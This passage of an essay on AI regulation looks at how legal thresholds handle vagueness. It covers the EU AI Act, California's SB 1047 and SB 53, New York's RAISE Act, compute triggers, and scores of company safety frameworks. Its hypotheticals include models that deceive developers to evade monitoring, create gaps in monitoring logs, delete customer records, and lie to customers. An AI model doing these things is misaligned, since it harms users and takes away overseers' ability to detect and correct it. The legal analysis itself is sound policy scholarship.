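The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* sets out how a provider can contest the classification. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The notice may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects them, the model stays in the class. When the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give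 new reasons.

If a training run used 2 × 10^25 operations but went badly, and the resulting model is no better than models from several years ago, the provider has a strong case that the model does not have systemic risk. Now suppose everyone agrees about what a model can do, and it is a borderline case of a model with systemic risk. Because the burden of proof is on the provider, its case will probably fail whichever account of vagueness is right, although "sufficiently substantiated" also has borderline cases.

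A good alignment record probably wouldn't help the provider challenge the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a challenge must be based on the model's capabilities. M0 and M1000 have the same capabilities, so M0's developer couldn't succeed just by pointing out that its model never misbehaves.

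Providers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared the Code with company policies, reports that signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, justify them and add safety margins. The institute found that xAI's numerical thresholds came closest to this. For loss of control, the company's August 2025 policy required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. That threshold is clear and measurable, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would meet it. The institute also found that xAI hadn't tied its thresholds to any particular threat or safeguard. A threshold can be precise without giving any reason to think that models below it are safe.

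### Two governors, two complaints

California's first attempt relied much more on a vague duty. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) records a bill that would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed such a risk. Four considerations would have been relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks. None would have been conclusive, so, as in the case of the tugs without radios, doing what competitors did would have been evidence of care but not a complete defence.

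When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected to its most exact part, the trigger based on computation and cost, rather than to the vagueness of "reasonable". In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

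Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has a trigger of the same kind and size. The main change was in the duties. The California Legislature had left out the general duty of reasonable care and the ban on risky releases, and mainly required developers to publish documents and report incidents. This may explain why Newsom accepted a trigger so much like the one he had criticized. If a crude trigger covers a harmless model, the developer has to write some reports, which is a much lighter burden than being unable to release the model.

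The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally banned developers from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the text with one that closely follows California's law and has no such ban. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

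| Text | Models covered | People harmed | Property damage | Ban on release at "unreasonable risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Yes |
| RAISE as first passed (2025) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Yes |
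| SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | No |
| RAISE as amended (2026) | Over 10^26 operations | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | No |

### "Material", "reasonable" and "single incident"

The numbers in the table make "catastrophe" more exact. One text sets the threshold for "mass casualties" at 100 people, and another sets it at more than 50. Both thresholds are acceptable, and no fact about disasters favours one over the other.

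But the definition that contains these numbers is still vague. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to that much harm in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

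Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 60 people. The death toll is high enough to meet the definition, but the definition doesn't specify whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is "material". Britain's limit for such accidents does specify a probability, 1 in 5,000 a year. "Single incident" is also unclear. If one agent causes three accidents in a week and each kills 20 people, the developer could count one incident with 60 deaths or three with 20 each. AISI had the same difficulty counting what Mythos 5 did in the hacking exercise.

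These two laws come closest to covering misalignment in their lists of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Very few of M60's lapses would qualify. A model that deletes a customer's records and then admits to the deletion hasn't deceived anyone, and a model that lies to a customer about a deadline hasn't deceived its developer. M1000 could go wrong in one in ten high-stakes runs without causing a reportable incident.

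The word "reasonable" still appears in less central provisions. In both states, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk doesn't break the rule against such statements if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". In California, whistleblower protections apply only if the employee has "reasonable cause" to believe that something is wrong.

In New York, the word also helps determine a deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that it has. Suppose engineers at noon on Monday find a gap in a monitoring log, on Wednesday find a second gap, and on Friday find the model's instructions for creating both. If the belief became reasonable on Monday, the report is due at noon on Thursday, and if it became reasonable on Friday, the following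 Monday. Seventy-two hours is exact, but the moment from which the developer has to count them isn't. (California allows 15 days from discovering the incident, so a dispute over a day or two matters less.)

### A model just under the line

Suppose a developer trains M60 with 9.9 × 10^25 operations. That is almost ten times the European threshold, but M60 isn't a "frontier model" in California or New York, where the threshold is 10^26. The developer then retrains it with another 2 × 10^24 operations, which cuts its lapses from 60 in 10,000 runs to five and turns a borderline model into a clearly aligned one. Both states count later training, so the total is now 1.01 × 10^26, M60 is a frontier model, and the developer has new duties.

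This is over-inclusion, in which a trigger covers a model that the legislature had little reason to worry about. Under-inclusion is usually worse. A competitor's model that behaves like M1000 falls outside both states' definitions if its training stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and so does a small model that specializes in dangerous biology. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may require another law.

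The gap also grows over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. That is just above the European threshold but far below the American one. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls computation an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it at most as an "initial filter" to find models that need a closer look.

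Developers can also stay below the threshold on purpose, for example by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one so that it has similar abilities. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses it only internally, and sells a distilled version that took 10^25. The large model still makes the company a frontier developer, but on the most natural reading of SB 53, the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report about the model its customers use. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, but the amended version has no such clause.

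Even the trigger isn't exact, because a frontier model must first be a "foundation model", trained on a "broad" set of data and adaptable to a "wide range" of tasks. A large model that works only with proteins and other molecules could be a borderline case. This rarely matters for a company that builds a chatbot. Before training starts, the company can usually work out whether it will exceed 10^26 operations, but it can't work out whether the resulting model will be aligned.

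### Promises that are hard to break

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. If a company fails to follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's amended act has a similar rule, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The wording of a company's framework therefore affects what a state can enforce.

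In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher made the first assessment of each part, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. The criteria fell into four groups, which counted equally towards the overall score.

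| Area | Median | Highest company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. That score is triple the median.

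Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what companies will do or to tell whether they have kept their word. Some of these commitments are vague in the philosophical sense, meaning that they have borderline cases, but others are not. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable", which are vague in this sense. A number could make "severe" more exact. "We may consider pausing" has hardly any borderline violations, because a company can hardly violate it at all, so it needs a firm "will" instead. A promise to "develop" safeguards is mostly too general and needs a list of the safeguards.

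The law may even reward weak wording. Suppose one company promises to withdraw any model with 50 or more lapses in 10,000 runs, and another says it may consider withdrawing a model whose misbehaviour is severe. If both keep selling their models, the attorney general has a simple case against the first company for M60 and probably no case against the second for M400. New York's act, unlike California's, requires companies to describe their approach "in detail", but that phrase is also vague. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring protocols specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

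There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. Stelling and colleagues judged what the companies had written, not what they did or whether their methods worked, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. Their organization, SaferAI, also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. They acknowledge that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp. They published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers who would draw that boundary elsewhere can adjust the scores.

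### Stipulate, presume or grade

Hochul wanted more specific obligations and Newsom wanted more adaptable ones, and each was right about a different part of a law. The trigger should be exact, even though it will sometimes give the wrong result, because thousands of companies need to know whether the law applies to them and most should be able to find out without hiring a lawyer. Kaplow's analysis supports governing the few companies that train the largest models with a standard rather than an exact rule, because their cases will be rare and will differ a lot.

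A legislature can also keep an exact threshold adaptable by letting another body change it. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, without a new law. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test of whether a model is "aligned" would do badly on all three criteria. DWT points out that New York's regulator has broader power than California's to write rules implementing the act, and that the federal government may try to override both states' laws. A vagueness challenge to these laws would be harder to win than Rudy Stanko's, at least where the penalties are civil.

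A supervaluationist would advise a legislator to set a precise line and admit that it is a choice. SB 53's stated aim is to cover models "at the frontier", and a threshold of 10^26 training operations is one way to make that phrase exact. This account also gives a reason to move the line. If a model trained with 10^25 operations becomes one of the best in the world, it is clearly at the frontier, so a line that excludes it is no longer acceptable.

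An epistemicist can accept a stipulated line too, because a newly defined legal term doesn't have to match the hidden boundary of any ordinary word. But if a statute banned the release of models that aren't "aligned" and left the word undefined, M61's developer would have no fair warning. An epistemicist therefore has good reason to prefer a presumption that a developer can rebut. Rebuttal allows people to correct the mistakes they can recognize, such as the large model that turned out badly, and the burden of proof decides the remaining cases.

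A degree theorist would prefer duties that increase gradually. SB 53 has two levels of duty, but the higher one depends on the company's revenue, so a startup with a very dangerous model and no revenue has only the lighter duties. A graded law might require ten hours of outside testing for each lapse above ten in 10,000 runs. M5 would need none, M60 would need 500 hours and M61 would need 510, so no single lapse would make much difference. But developers would then have a reason to choose easy tests, and making a model look well behaved is easier than hiding the size of a training run.

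A legislator who wanted to use the word "aligned" anyway could combine the three approaches. The law could name a test and an independent body to run it, and presume that a model is aligned if it lapses fewer than 11 times in 10,000 runs and not aligned if it lapses 200 times or more. Strong evidence from real use would overturn either presumption. A developer could release a model that fell between the two thresholds, but with more monitoring for M150 than for M60. M60's developer would know its obligations, and a court could enforce them without deciding whether M60 is aligned.
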